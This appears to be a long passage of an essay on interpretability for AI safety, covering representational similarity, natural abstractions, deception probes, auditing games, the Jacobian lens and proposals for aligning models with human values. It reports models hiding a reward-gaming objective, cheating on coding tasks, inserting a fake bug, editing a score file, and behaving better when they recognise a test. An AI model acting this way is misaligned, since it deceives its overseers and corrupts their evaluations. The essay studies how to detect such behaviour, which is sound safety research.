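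The third premise has a theorem of its own. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, review it for a family of models that includes language models and ordinary classifiers. Such a model turns an input $x$ into a vector $f(x)$ and has a vector $g(y)$ for each possible output $y$, such as the next token. It predicts

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)^{T}g(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(f(x)^{T}g(y'))}.$$

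To compare two such models, choose one output $y_0$ as a reference. The sum in the denominator cancels, which leaves

$$\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = f(x)^{T}\bigl(g(y) - g(y_0)\bigr).$$

If the models make the same predictions, the left side is the same for both. With $M$-dimensional representations, choose $M$ outputs and put the vectors $g(y) - g(y_0)$ into the columns of a matrix $L$. Writing $L'$ and $f'$ for the second model, we get $L^{T}f(x) = L'^{T}f'(x)$. If $L$ is invertible, then

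$$f(x) = (L^{T})^{-1}L'^{T}f'(x),$$

so one representation is a linear transformation of the other. The theorem assumes *diversity*, meaning that the vectors for different inputs and outputs span the whole space. This is easy to satisfy in GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

The result covers only the final representation, from which the model computes its predictions. Nielsen and colleagues describe extending it to earlier layers as an open problem. The result also guarantees only that the subspaces match, so any closer match would have to come from the sparsity in the first two premises.

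A greater difficulty is that real networks never make exactly the same predictions. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can make almost identical predictions even when no linear map comes close to matching their representations. They measure the difference in predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions and gives more weight to likely outcomes.

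Suppose two models each give "cat" a probability of 99.9% for the same photograph. The first gives "dog" 0.09% and "ship" 0.01%, and the second reverses these. The KL divergence between them is only about 0.002, because it gives such unlikely answers little weight. But the formula above depends on the ratio of the probabilities. In the first model, $f(x)^{T}(g(\text{dog}) - g(\text{ship}))$ is $\log 9$, or about 2.2, which puts the photograph on the dog side of the space. In the second it is −2.2, which puts the photograph on the ship side.

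The proof extends this to every class by rearranging the clusters of inputs together with their output vectors. Making the output vectors longer increases the models' confidence without moving the inputs. In a simulation, increasing the vectors' length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which measures similarity from 0 to 1 under the best linear match, never rose above 0.001.

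Nielsen and colleagues found a milder version in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one run, and between the cars and the horses in another. The test losses were almost equal (1.19 and 1.18), but the correlation was only 0.55.

This example shows that networks with similar scores can have dissimilar representations, but the networks' predictions were not nearly equal, since the KL divergence was about 1.1. The networks also had only two dimensions for ten categories, so the clusters could easily end up in different orders. Still, a language model also has far more tokens than dimensions, so the same kind of rearrangement could happen there.

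To get a positive result, Nielsen and colleagues define a stricter distance between predictions, based on how differences in log probabilities vary across inputs and outputs. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match, is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of dimensions. The bound is informative only when it is below 1. With 768 dimensions, $\epsilon$ must therefore be below 0.00065. The CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for the bound to be useful even with two dimensions.

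In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had smaller distances of this kind and more similar representations. Width may produce agreement in practice, but the theorem doesn't explain why wide networks make closer predictions. Crispness doesn't explain it either, since the experiments didn't require the features to be sparse.

### A common cause

The fourth argument accepts that agreement and human-likeness tend to occur together but denies that one produces the other:

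1. Today's networks share human-made data, similar architectures and similar training pressures.
2. Learners that share these conditions tend to arrive at similar features.
3. The data record what people notice and name, so many of those features match human concepts.

If ten networks trained on photographs from the internet have the same feature, an eleventh trained in the same way will probably have it too. Whether people also have it depends on how far they share the conditions that produced it in the networks.

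*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* develops the second premise through a comparison with convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies despite very different ancestors, because both have to move quickly and efficiently through water. But that shape depends on having a backbone. Squid, which have no backbone, are also predators in water but evolved a completely different form. Similarly, learners may converge on an abstraction only if they share some other feature.

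The essay argues that every learner is under pressure to compress, because computation and memory are always limited. Describing every atom in an apple would take about $10^{25}$ numbers, but treating the apple as an object with a position and a momentum is often enough. Almost any learner that deals with things of that size should therefore have a concept of an object. Other concepts depend on more specific conditions. Aliens might share our concepts of arithmetic and geometry because they live in the same physical universe, and our concepts of containers and obstacles if they act at a similar scale. They would probably need human data to learn about money and promises.

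On this view, convergence is evidence about learners and their circumstances, and only sometimes about the world. The essay is mainly about whether AI systems and people share a concept of goodness or only agree on familiar cases.

A commenter who works from the natural abstraction hypothesis replied that the distinction was unclear. The commenter argued that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use few resources, are nearly universal, and that the hypothesis would be too weak to be interesting if learners had to share more than these. The work on multi-resolution classifiers counts against this reply if their features really are closer to human ones, because ordinary classifiers already faced both pressures and learned different features.

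Another commenter objected that "natural" clusters depend on how one measures similarity. Colours that are close together in terms of red, green and blue can be far apart in terms of hue, saturation and lightness. A third replied that natural abstraction research avoids this problem by using information instead of distance. If dots on a page come from two sources and someone smoothly warps the page, the clusters may no longer be visible, but one can still, in principle, work out which source each dot probably came from.

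The reply is correct about the two conditions for a natural latent. Re-describing $X_1$ or $X_2$ separately, without losing information, leaves both conditions unchanged. But replacing the pair with $X_1 + X_2$ and $X_1 - X_2$ can change both, because each new part mixes the old ones. The theory therefore needs a division of the world into parts, though not a privileged measure of similarity.

### Noticing the clean features

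The amount of agreement between networks that needs explaining depends on which features researchers count. A unit that detects edges or curves is easy to recognise, so researchers notice when several networks have one. They are much less likely to list a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs as a universal feature, and that mixture may occur in only one network.

Suppose a network has 1,000 units, of which 200 are easy to recognise and 800 are not. If 90% of the recognisable units and 10% of the others have counterparts in a second network, then 26% of all the units do. Someone who examines only the recognisable units will report 90%. Examining only those units also makes shared features look more human-like than they are, because it leaves out any that people can't recognise.

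Counting every feature, including the unrecognisable ones, avoids this. Ognev and colleagues did so when they measured overlap across all the active entries of their shared dictionary. The mixed units might also be a product of superposition. If so, separating their features could reveal agreement that a comparison of single units misses.

The recognisable cases are also unrepresentative in another way. Edge detectors efficiently encode small patches of almost any natural image, so it isn't surprising that different networks learn them. That argument gives much less reason to expect networks to represent dogs or money alike, because those categories depend more on what is in the data.

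More varied data would help, but it wouldn't be independent of people. Satellite images and medical scans, for example, come from instruments that people designed to measure things they cared about. Two networks trained on such data could still agree because of the choices people made in collecting it.

### Separating the world from the shared conditions

The natural abstraction hypothesis and the common-cause argument both predict that today's networks will agree with one another and partly with people, so more comparisons of these networks with one another or with people can't decide between the two. *The Concept of Representation in ML* makes a similar point about the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

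A better test would keep the world the same and change the conditions that networks share. Researchers could simulate a physical environment and calculate in advance which summaries of it are natural latents. They would train networks with different architectures and objectives, some on simulated camera images and others on simulated sonar, without any human text or labels. They would focus on summaries that every sensor reveals, preferably including some that people have no word for.

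If agreement between the networks comes mainly from the structure of the world, they should all learn these summaries once they predict the environment well. If it comes mainly from the shared conditions, it should fall as researchers remove those conditions, even when the networks still predict equally well. Testing whether the networks learn a human category that isn't a natural latent would be less useful, because under both explanations, networks trained without human data should miss it.

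The test has to measure how good the predictions are, since the theorem doesn't apply to a network that has failed to learn the environment. Agreement across all the sensors would support the first and third parts of the natural abstraction hypothesis, but only a separate experiment with human participants could show whether people recognise the same summaries or can learn them.

Fu and colleagues' work on addition is a small version of such a test. The remainders that networks learned depended on the base, even though quantities add up the same way in every notation. This suggests that the convergence comes from shared notation rather than the structure of arithmetic. The explanation may differ for other features. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* accepts that natural latents are one important source of convergence, so convergence could come from the world for temperature and from human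 data for money.

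## What inspecting a model for dangerous reasoning requires

People deciding whether to release a model need to know whether it will, for example, deceive its users, but they don't need to know why different networks learn similar representations. Behavioural tests can't fully settle how a model will behave, because it may behave well in every situation the testers thought of and badly in one they missed. Olah's *Interpretability* (2021) compares the problem with ordinary software, where engineers catch unforeseen faults by reading the code. If researchers could turn a network's weights into something readable, they could catch its faults the same way.

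Inspecting a model for dangerous reasoning might work in at least four ways. Researchers could list all of the model's features, detect one known danger, search for a goal that nobody suspected, or reuse what they learned from another model.

### Listing every feature

The most ambitious plan is to list every feature in a model and check that none is dangerous. Elhage and colleagues gave this argument its best-known form in 2022. With a full list, researchers could make claims about everything the network computes, which no finite set of tests can support. The idea is slightly older, since Hubinger reported in 2019 that Olah thought people could understand a network by inspecting every neuron, given enough effort. The argument has four premises:

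1. The network's computation splits into features that each carry one thing (crispness).
2. The list contains all of them (completeness).
3. Someone can tell what each feature does (human-likeness).
4. Any dangerous behaviour would be visible in the features and the connections between them.

The connections matter because harmless features can combine into something harmful. Under one definition Olah offers, a model deceives when it represents a statement as false and produces it anyway. A model that checks facts needs a feature for false statements, and every language model needs features for making statements. These features are alarming only when one drives the other. Elhage and colleagues therefore call the list a significant step towards ruling out certain *circuits*, or groups of connected features.

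Without crispness, the argument fails even if the list is complete. Olah gives the example of an audit for bias. If a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, the auditor has probably found a bias. But if a neuron for wheels, females and trees excites a neuron for cars, nurses and waterfalls, the single weight between them could reflect any of nine connections, including a harmless one from wheels to cars. Accurate descriptions of both neurons aren't enough for the auditor to tell what the network is doing.

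But the individual neurons don't have to be crisp. Elhage and colleagues explain that if researchers know the direction of every feature, they can usually "unfold" the activations into those of a larger network with one neuron per feature. The method, compressed sensing, recovers a long list of numbers from a shorter one when most numbers in the long list are zero.

A dictionary of directions is hard to make complete, because nobody knows in advance how many directions there should be. This problem doesn't arise in a network with one feature per neuron, where a list of the neurons is already complete. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei reports that Anthropic, the company he heads, found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He says even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the features found would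 be about 3% of the total or less.

If the known features were a random 3%, a search would have a 97% chance of missing a dangerous mechanism that depended on one feature, and a 95% chance of finding at least one part of a mechanism with 100 features. But the known features are not a random sample, because training an autoencoder favors features that are often active. Language models also store very rare features. Elhage and colleagues note that models contain information about some people who probably come up less than once in a million tokens. A feature that matters only in unusual circumstances is therefore especially likely to be missing from the known features.

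The list must also cover unusual inputs. Elhage and colleagues found that in their toy models, features that occur together tend to sit at right angles to one another, so it may be possible to understand a network on a narrow range of inputs without solving superposition in general. But they warn that safety requires an account that holds on all inputs, including ones unlike the training data.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, asks how researchers would know that they hadn't missed the deceptive part of a model, and whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of it. A commenter suggested that anyone who understands 99.9% of a model could avoid this problem by running only that part.

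That is a good answer in principle, because the unexplained part could then do no harm, but it requires the understood part to be useful by itself. Another commenter replied that, as far as they knew, existing explanations cover at most 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that they address. A separate reply argued that a sparse autoencoder can reproduce activations without anyone understanding them, since the exact strength of each entry may carry information that its description leaves out.

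Finally, the list of features may be crisp and complete but include some that nobody can recognise. One of Olah's tests for fully understanding a network works like a proof by induction. The researcher starts from what every neuron in one layer does and shows that the weights produce the claimed behaviour in the next layer. A single unexplained feature leaves a gap in the explanation of every later feature that takes it as input. Olah acknowledges that the assumption that people can understand every feature is "doing a lot of work here".

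The features don't all need existing names, because people can sometimes learn new concepts, as the chess grandmasters did. But somebody would have to learn every unfamiliar concept on the list or find out by experiment what it does. The inventory argument therefore needs crispness, completeness and at least a learnable form of human-likeness. It doesn't need agreement with other models, although that could save work.

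Developers could also try to build a model whose features are easier to list. In the toy models, penalising activity in the hidden layer removes superposition but makes the network less accurate. Elhage and colleagues expect that removing superposition would make real models with a fixed number of neurons much less accurate, because superposition lets a network act as if it had more neurons. They suggest the loss of accuracy might be smaller in designs that run only a few blocks of neurons on each input, since adding neurons then takes little extra computation.

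### Detecting one known danger

A detector requires much less. Researchers collect examples of a model being deceptive and being honest, train a linear probe to tell the two sets of activations apart, and run the probe on new conversations. The labels must be correct, and a direction must separate deceptive from honest activations in both the examples and the new conversations.

Inspecting a model for dangerous reasoning doesn't require individual units to be crisp. In the four-shapes example, a probe can recover colour perfectly from network B, although none of B's units represents only colour. Completeness isn't required either, because the probe works without an account of the other features.

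Superposition can still cause false alarms. Elhage and colleagues warn against judging an input by how closely its activations resemble known examples of deception, because unrelated features can point partly in the same direction. Suppose 20 unrelated features are active with strength 1 and each has a cosine of 0.1 with the deception direction. Together they produce a reading of 2, twice what deception would produce at strength 1. If the overlaps have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the typical error is about 0.45.

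Probes have worked well for the related problem of detecting harmful requests. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda discussed his team's finding that simple probes do this better than sparse autoencoders. According to the interview's summary, probes are 99.9% accurate, even on requests worded to get past a model's usual refusals. Probes are also cheap enough to run on every request, while having another language model read each conversation might cost 100 times as much.

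Even at that accuracy, most alarms could be false. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the probe has the same error rate on harmful and harmless requests, a million requests would produce about 100 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. The probe would then work best as a filter that selects conversations for closer inspection.

Deception is also harder to label than harmful requests. A person can usually judge from the text whether a request is harmful, but a false statement might be a lie, a mistake or a line in a story. Suppose a model has one feature for whether a statement is false, $f$, and a weaker one for whether it intends to mislead, $d$. Each is $+1$ for yes and $-1$ for no, and the activations are $(3f, d)$. The training examples are all either lies, where both features are $+1$, or honest truths, where both are $-1$. A standard probe learns the direction between the two groups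 and gives each statement the score

$$3 \times 3f + 1 \times d = 9f + d.$$

| Statement | $f$ | $d$ | Score | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 1 | 1 | 10 | Deceptive |
| Honest truth | −1 | −1 | −10 | Honest |
| True but misleading statement | −1 | 1 | −8 | Honest |
| Sentence in a story | 1 | −1 | 8 | Deceptive |

The probe classifies every training example correctly but misclassifies the other two cases with high confidence. It has learned to detect falsehood instead of deception, because the two always occurred together in the training examples.

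Testing for causal use wouldn't reveal that the probe has found falsehood rather than deception. If the model relies on its falsehood feature, removing the probe's direction will change its answers, so the probe will appear to have found something important. Adding misleading truths and fiction to the probe's training examples would help, but someone has to think of them. If the model's own concept is something like "claims this user can't check", labels based on the human concept of deception will match it only where the two overlap. A detector therefore needs one of the model's concepts, deception, to be human-like, at least in the situations where the detector has to work.

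Whether the model uses a signal matters less for detection, because a signal it doesn't use can still be a good warning. The shared signals that predict correct answers seem to be an example. But a signal may stop predicting the model's behaviour in new situations, and this is less likely for signals the model relies on.

Even a successful intervention can have more than one explanation. Nanda gives the example of an experiment that edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave train directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have changed the stored fact. Later work suggested that the edit had added a much stronger signal for "Rome" without deleting the original fact. When someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer "Rome".

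### Searching for a goal nobody suspected

Auditors look for problems that nobody has specified, whereas a detector can only find what its designers had in mind. Hubinger describes an early version of an audit called the *auditing game*. One researcher alters an image classifier, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to use interpretability tools to work out what changed, without looking at the classifier's mistakes.

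In 2025, Sam Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar game with a language model. They trained it to believe that *reward models*, which score a model's answers during training, have certain biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water. The model learned to satisfy these biases and hide this aim from users. Several teams then tried to discover the aim, some with access to the model's internals and some without.

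Amodei reports that multiple teams succeeded and that some used interpretability tools productively. According to the summary of Wiblin's interview, the teams with sparse autoencoders won. Neither account shows that the tools were essential. A commenter on Nanda's post says that a method without internal access, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets it continue, also worked very well on this model. The commenter suspects that this would be less effective on a commercial model, whose developers shape its answers more carefully.

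The success with autoencoders relied on human-likeness, because someone had to recognise that an entry pointed towards the objective. It didn't require a complete dictionary, because one useful entry is enough to start an investigation, even though a dictionary trained from a different seed might not contain it. Crispness helps, because a clean entry is easier to recognise than a mixed one.

The experiment favoured the auditors in two ways. Their task was to find out what was wrong, so they knew there was something to find and could keep looking. The objective was also one that people had invented and described in words, whereas a goal that arose by accident might have no such description. An audit that finds nothing shows that the model has no hidden goal only if the audit would have found one, which again requires completeness.

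### Reading the words a model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, returned to the same model with a tool called the *Jacobian lens*. It looks for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. At layer $\ell$ and position $t$, they measure how a tiny change in the activations $h_{\ell,t}$ affects the final layer at that position and every later one. They then average over positions and 1,000 prompts:

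$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying an activation vector by $J_\ell$ gives a rough prediction of its effect on the final layer. The model's output matrix then converts this prediction into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Averaging over many prompts separates the model's general disposition to mention something from effects specific to one sentence.

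For example, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2 - 2$ silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word appeared in the text.

The lens ranked "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 tokens for the model with the hidden objective. This happened on questions about the model itself, requests for recipes and even unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model trained without the objective. An older method, which applies the output matrix without correcting for the layers in between, did not surface either word in the misaligned model.

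The contrast is clear, but the researchers already knew the objective and counted the two words that fitted it. Most of the other top words were ordinary ones for an AI assistant, such as "chat" and "bot". To test how useful the lens is for discovering hidden goals, auditors could examine readouts from several models without knowing which, if any, had one.

A second test used a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were prominent in the lens at the start of the model's answers but almost absent in a clean version. These words were already common after the model had trained on documents describing the cheats, before any reinforcement learning on coding tasks. At that stage, they might have reflected the content of those documents rather than a tendency to cheat. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the signal,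 which is better evidence of a link with behaviour. The lens showed no signal on prompts unrelated to coding, so an auditor would also have to choose the right prompts.

This method depends mainly on the assumption of human-likeness in the naming sense. The lens provides one direction per token, so it can only name concepts that have a one-token name. "Prompt injection", a trick that hides instructions in material a model reads, shows up as two separate words. The lens also ranks words even when none of them fits. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't interpret some readouts, and don't know whether these were noise or concepts without short names.

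The method makes a much weaker assumption about crispness. Tokens outnumber dimensions, so their directions overlap and an activation vector can be written as a sum of them in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues choose a sparse sum, usually of at most 25 directions. This sum never explains more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

That small part has a large effect on what the model reports. In one experiment, the model silently chose an item from a category, and the researchers replaced the representation of its choice with that of another item. Replacing only the part the lens directions captured put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the rest, which held about 93% of the variance, did so in 5%. But when Anthropic's researchers blocked the part the lens captures, the model still produced fluent text and recalled simple facts. The lens therefore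 doesn't capture a great deal of the model's computation.

The lens can help audit a model's reasoning, but it can't provide a complete list of that reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring with the lens is sufficient, because well-practised behaviour, possibly including harmful behaviour, may not pass through the representations it reads.

### What developers do now

Anthropic's researchers have also applied the lens to transcripts from the pre-release safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert a fake one. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed its plan, and "fake" before any word about deception appeared in its text. In another, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" while the model typed the false values.

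In these cases, the lens helped to interpret misconduct that people could have found by reading the transcript. Gurnee and colleagues suggest using it to flag transcripts for review, which is practical because it needs only one matrix multiplication per layer. Its usefulness for this would depend on how many harmful transcripts it flags that other methods miss, and how many harmless ones it flags by mistake.

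The researchers also tested whether the lens directions affect decisions. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, and in 71% of them it remarked that the situation was a test. After the researchers removed directions for words such as "fictional" and "scenario", it made such remarks in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 runs. Recognising the test therefore contributed to its good behaviour, though it still refused in most runs and often gave ethical reasons.

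Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand models completely. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda explains that the team now judges methods by their performance on tasks tied to specific safety goals. He cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises tests, in which adding a direction to the activations worked better than more complex methods. The team's approach has more in common with detectors and audits than with the inventory.

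### Carrying a finding to another model

Developers release new models often and would like to avoid inspecting each one from scratch. Olah argues that shared features give researchers a starting point for understanding future models. He also proposes *model diffing*, which would list the differences between two models so that auditors need to check only what has changed. How closely the models' representations must agree depends on what researchers want to carry over from one model to the next.

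Reusing a method on another model may not require the two models' representations to agree. Researchers can train a new probe on the same labelled examples, or compute a new Jacobian lens for each model. The lens also makes models easy to compare, because its directions are labelled with words. Gurnee and colleagues gave a base model and its finished version a message from a user who had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. At the same point in the message, the finished model's lens showed "dangerous", while the base model's showed words such as "pain". They could see this difference without matching any features between the models.

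Reusing a trained probe requires a linear map between the representations. Suppose the first model's activations are $f_1 = Mf_2$, where $f_2$ are the second model's. A probe $w$ for the first model then becomes $M^{T}w$ for the second, because

$$w^{T}f_1 = w^{T}Mf_2 = (M^{T}w)^{T}f_2.$$

In the four-shapes example, the colour probe for network A is $(1, 0)$. The map to network B turns it into $(0.87, 0.5)$, the weights that read colour from B. This is the subspace level on the ladder of agreement. The match only has to hold along the probe's direction, but researchers must estimate the map from inputs that vary in the property the probe detects. If their sample contains no deception, the map may be accurate on average but wrong for deception.

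This risk remains even when the similarity score is high. For example, two networks might each have 100 independent units of equal variance and share 99 of them. The remaining unit detects deception in the first network and does something unrelated in the second. The networks' linear CKA is 0.99, but a deception probe trained on the first can't transfer to the second.

Claims about what a feature does require models to agree on its causal effects. In the dictionary that Ognev and colleagues trained on four language models in 2026, this agreement was weak. The models' scores correlated at 0.93 for descriptions of what activates an entry, but at only 0.37 for descriptions of its effects. Squared, these correlations mean that one model's scores account for about 86% of the variation in another's for activation, but only 14% for effects.

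Shared features are a good guide to where to look in a new model, but they are weak evidence that an intervention that reduced deception in one model will do so in the next. Model diffing has the same problem, because two versions of a model could have the same features and use them differently.

### How reliable inspection could become

Amodei hopes for something like an MRI scan for AI that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including deception and power-seeking. He argues that behaviour is an unreliable guide to deception, just as asking people whether they are terrorists is an unreliable way to find terrorists. In 2025 he wrote that Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He also wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose advanced AI within five to ten years, though powerful AI might arrive sooner.

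Nanda once held a similar view. He now thinks people who hold it apply a double standard, noticing the weaknesses of behavioural tests but overlooking equally serious ones in interpretability. Superposition and errors in the tools would limit confidence even if a model were not trying to hide its reasoning. He still expects inspection to be useful as one of several imperfect safeguards, and told Wiblin that finding deception with medium reliability would be "incredibly helpful". He is less sure what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

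Amodei and Nanda disagree less than this suggests, because they have different standards in mind. Amodei's goal for 2027 is to detect most problems, while Nanda suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Suppose behavioural tests miss one dangerous model in 10 and inspection misses half. If the misses are independent, adding inspection halves the misses to one in 20. For the two together to miss only one in 1,000, inspection would have to catch 99% of the dangerous models that pass the behavioural tests. If both methods tend to miss the same models, adding inspection helps much less.

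Nanda's argument is stronger against the inventory than against detectors and audits. Nobody can yet show that a list of features is complete, but detectors and audits can be useful without a complete list. Amodei's evidence comes mainly from an audit of this kind, but a scan that could show a model is free of dangerous reasoning would need something much closer to an inventory.

The table shows how much each argument depends on each property. "Required" means the argument fails without the property, and "helpful" means the property makes the argument easier to make or more trustworthy.

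| Argument | Crispness | Completeness | Human-likeness | Linear readability | Causal use | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every feature and rule out danger | Required, at least for directions | Required | Required for every feature (learnable is enough) | Helpful | Required | Helpful |
| Detect one known property with a probe | Helpful | Irrelevant | Required for that property | Required | Helpful | Irrelevant |
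| Find an unsuspected goal | Helpful | Helpful | Required for some trace of the goal | Helpful | Helpful | Irrelevant |
| Rule out an unsuspected goal | Required, at least for directions | Required | Required for every feature (learnable is enough) | Helpful | Required | Helpful |
| Reuse a trained probe in another model | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant to the transfer itself | Required | Helpful | Required for the probe's direction |
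| Reuse a claim about a feature's effects | Helpful | Irrelevant | Helpful | Helpful | Required | Required at the level of causal use |

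## What pointing a model at human values requires

Inspection might show that a model has a bad goal, but developers would still need to give it a better one. Nobody knows how to write down human values in full. Some researchers hope this won't be necessary, because a model that predicts people well must already contain a lot of information about what they want. If the model represents that information as a usable concept, developers could make the concept its goal by training or editing the model.

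### Alignment by default

John Wentworth described the training version in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He first imagines a model that simulates a few people molecule by molecule. It could predict everything they do, so in one sense it contains their values. But nobody could use those values as a goal without knowing which patterns of molecules they correspond to. Wentworth calls this correspondence the *embedding* of values in the model, and a model can predict accurately without having a simple embedding.

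The same is true of trees, yet many networks have a single unit or direction that responds to trees. Wentworth notes that this happens across a range of architectures and datasets, so it can't depend on anything very special about one network. He explains it with the natural abstraction hypothesis. He thinks "human" is a natural abstraction like "tree", and that values are part of what "human" summarises, much as branching patterns are part of what "tree" summarises.

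His argument has two main premises:

1. A model trained to predict the world ends up with a simple embedding of human values. Wentworth gives this a probability of about 70%.
2. When developers then train a system on data about what people want, it uses that concept as its goal. He gives this 10–20% if the first premise is true.

Multiplying these gives 7–14%, and his overall estimate is about 10%. He halves it for the long term, when the aligned system would have to help design its successors.

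The second premise is the weaker one because any data about what people want is only a proxy for their values. Suppose 2% of the answers in a training set look good but aren't, and raters approve of them. A system that uses the concept of human values will predict 98% of the ratings correctly, while one that models the raters will predict them all. A set of 50 ratings has a 36% chance of containing no such mistakes, in which case the two systems do equally well. A set of 1,000 will contain about 20, and training will favour the system that models the raters.

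Wentworth hopes that real data will be noisy enough to hide such patterns but good enough to show that human values are relevant. He warns that there may be no level of noise that meets both conditions. Developers could try many training objectives and keep the systems that seem to behave well, but this selects for systems that look aligned, which is the same proxy problem.

In the comments, Hubinger objected that a model can have a perfect concept of what its developers want without having that as its goal. A deceptive model would use the concept to predict what they will reward, while pursuing a different goal. Another commenter pointed out that human values may correlate with smiles, dopamine levels and presses of the reward button in the training data, so a unit that seems to represent values might represent one of those instead.

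Wentworth also qualified the first premise. He was fairly confident that the inputs to human values, the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident that the values themselves are. Two people can mean the same things by "freedom" and "safety" and still disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. A model could likewise share both concepts with us and make a trade-off that nobody would accept.

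### Editing the goal directly

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposes to avoid the second premise by editing the model, a strategy he calls "Just Retarget the Search". The strategy assumes that the model has an internal concept of a suitable target and a general-purpose search process that can look for ways to achieve whatever goal it is given. Researchers would find both and rewire the search so that the concept becomes its goal. Retargeting was still part of his research plan at the end of 2025, according to *The Plan − 2025 Update*.

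Wentworth guesses that a target such as "what the user intends" or "imitate a human" would be easier to express in a model's own concepts than human values. He also expects that researchers would have to build the target from several concepts, and repeat the edit during training so that a misaligned model doesn't develop first. If the edit works, it removes the risk that training gives the model some other goal, but researchers still have to choose the right target. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

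Much of the discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* was about whether models will have such a search process. One commenter doubted it, because searching through plans is slow and training rewards efficiency. If a model considers only ten plans and picks the best, what it does depends mostly on how it comes up with those ten, so changing how it picks might achieve little.

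Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, which relies on shortcuts that are useful only for winning. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, its table of solved endgames would be useless. Similarly, a model with the right concept of human values would still have to learn how its actions affect them in the long run. Until it did, models with more specialised skills could outperform it.

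Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment but not on the goal. In a maze, for instance, ignoring the walls gives a straight-line estimate of the distance to any exit. He also pointed out that people switch goals all the time, and listed tasks a colleague had handled, from finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice to setting a website's moderation policies. The first commenter eventually accepted that a model could work this way, but still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to what they were trained on.

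The table shows what each premise needs. The first two belong to both proposals.

| Premise | Human-likeness | Separability | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has a concept that matches the target | Required, including on unfamiliar cases | Not required | Evidence only |
| The concept has a simple embedding | Not required | Required | Evidence only |
| Training adopts the concept as the goal (alignment by default) | Not required | Required, so that using the concept is easy | Irrelevant |
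| Researchers can identify the concept (retargeting) | Required, in the naming sense | Required | Helpful for knowing where to look |
| The model has a search process that researchers can redirect (retargeting) | Not required | Required between the search and its goal | Evidence only |

Each proposal concerns a single model, so agreement between models counts only as evidence. Once researchers have found and verified the right concept in one model, it doesn't matter whether other models share it.

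### The diamond in the vault

Both proposals assume that the model has a concept close enough to a human one. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask what developers could do if they did not make that assumption. In their example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault full of locks, sensors and other devices. Many of its plans are too complicated for people to follow, so the system predicts what the vault's camera will show for each plan, and people judge the predicted video.

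A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or tampers with the camera, can produce a perfect video. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense represent the swap or the tampering. The problem is getting the system to report this information. An obvious approach is to add a second output, the *reporter*, which uses the system's internal predictions to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer.

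This training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* reports what the system's own model of the world implies about the diamond. The *human simulator* reports what a person would believe about the diamond after seeing the video and the plan.

| What happens | Camera | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Shows the diamond | Yes | Yes |
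| A thief takes it in plain view | Shows an empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it after undetectable tampering | Shows the diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contains only cases like the first two, so both reporters get perfect scores. If the labellers ever make a mistake, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces the mistake. Alignment by default has the same problem when training favours a model of the raters over a concept of human values.

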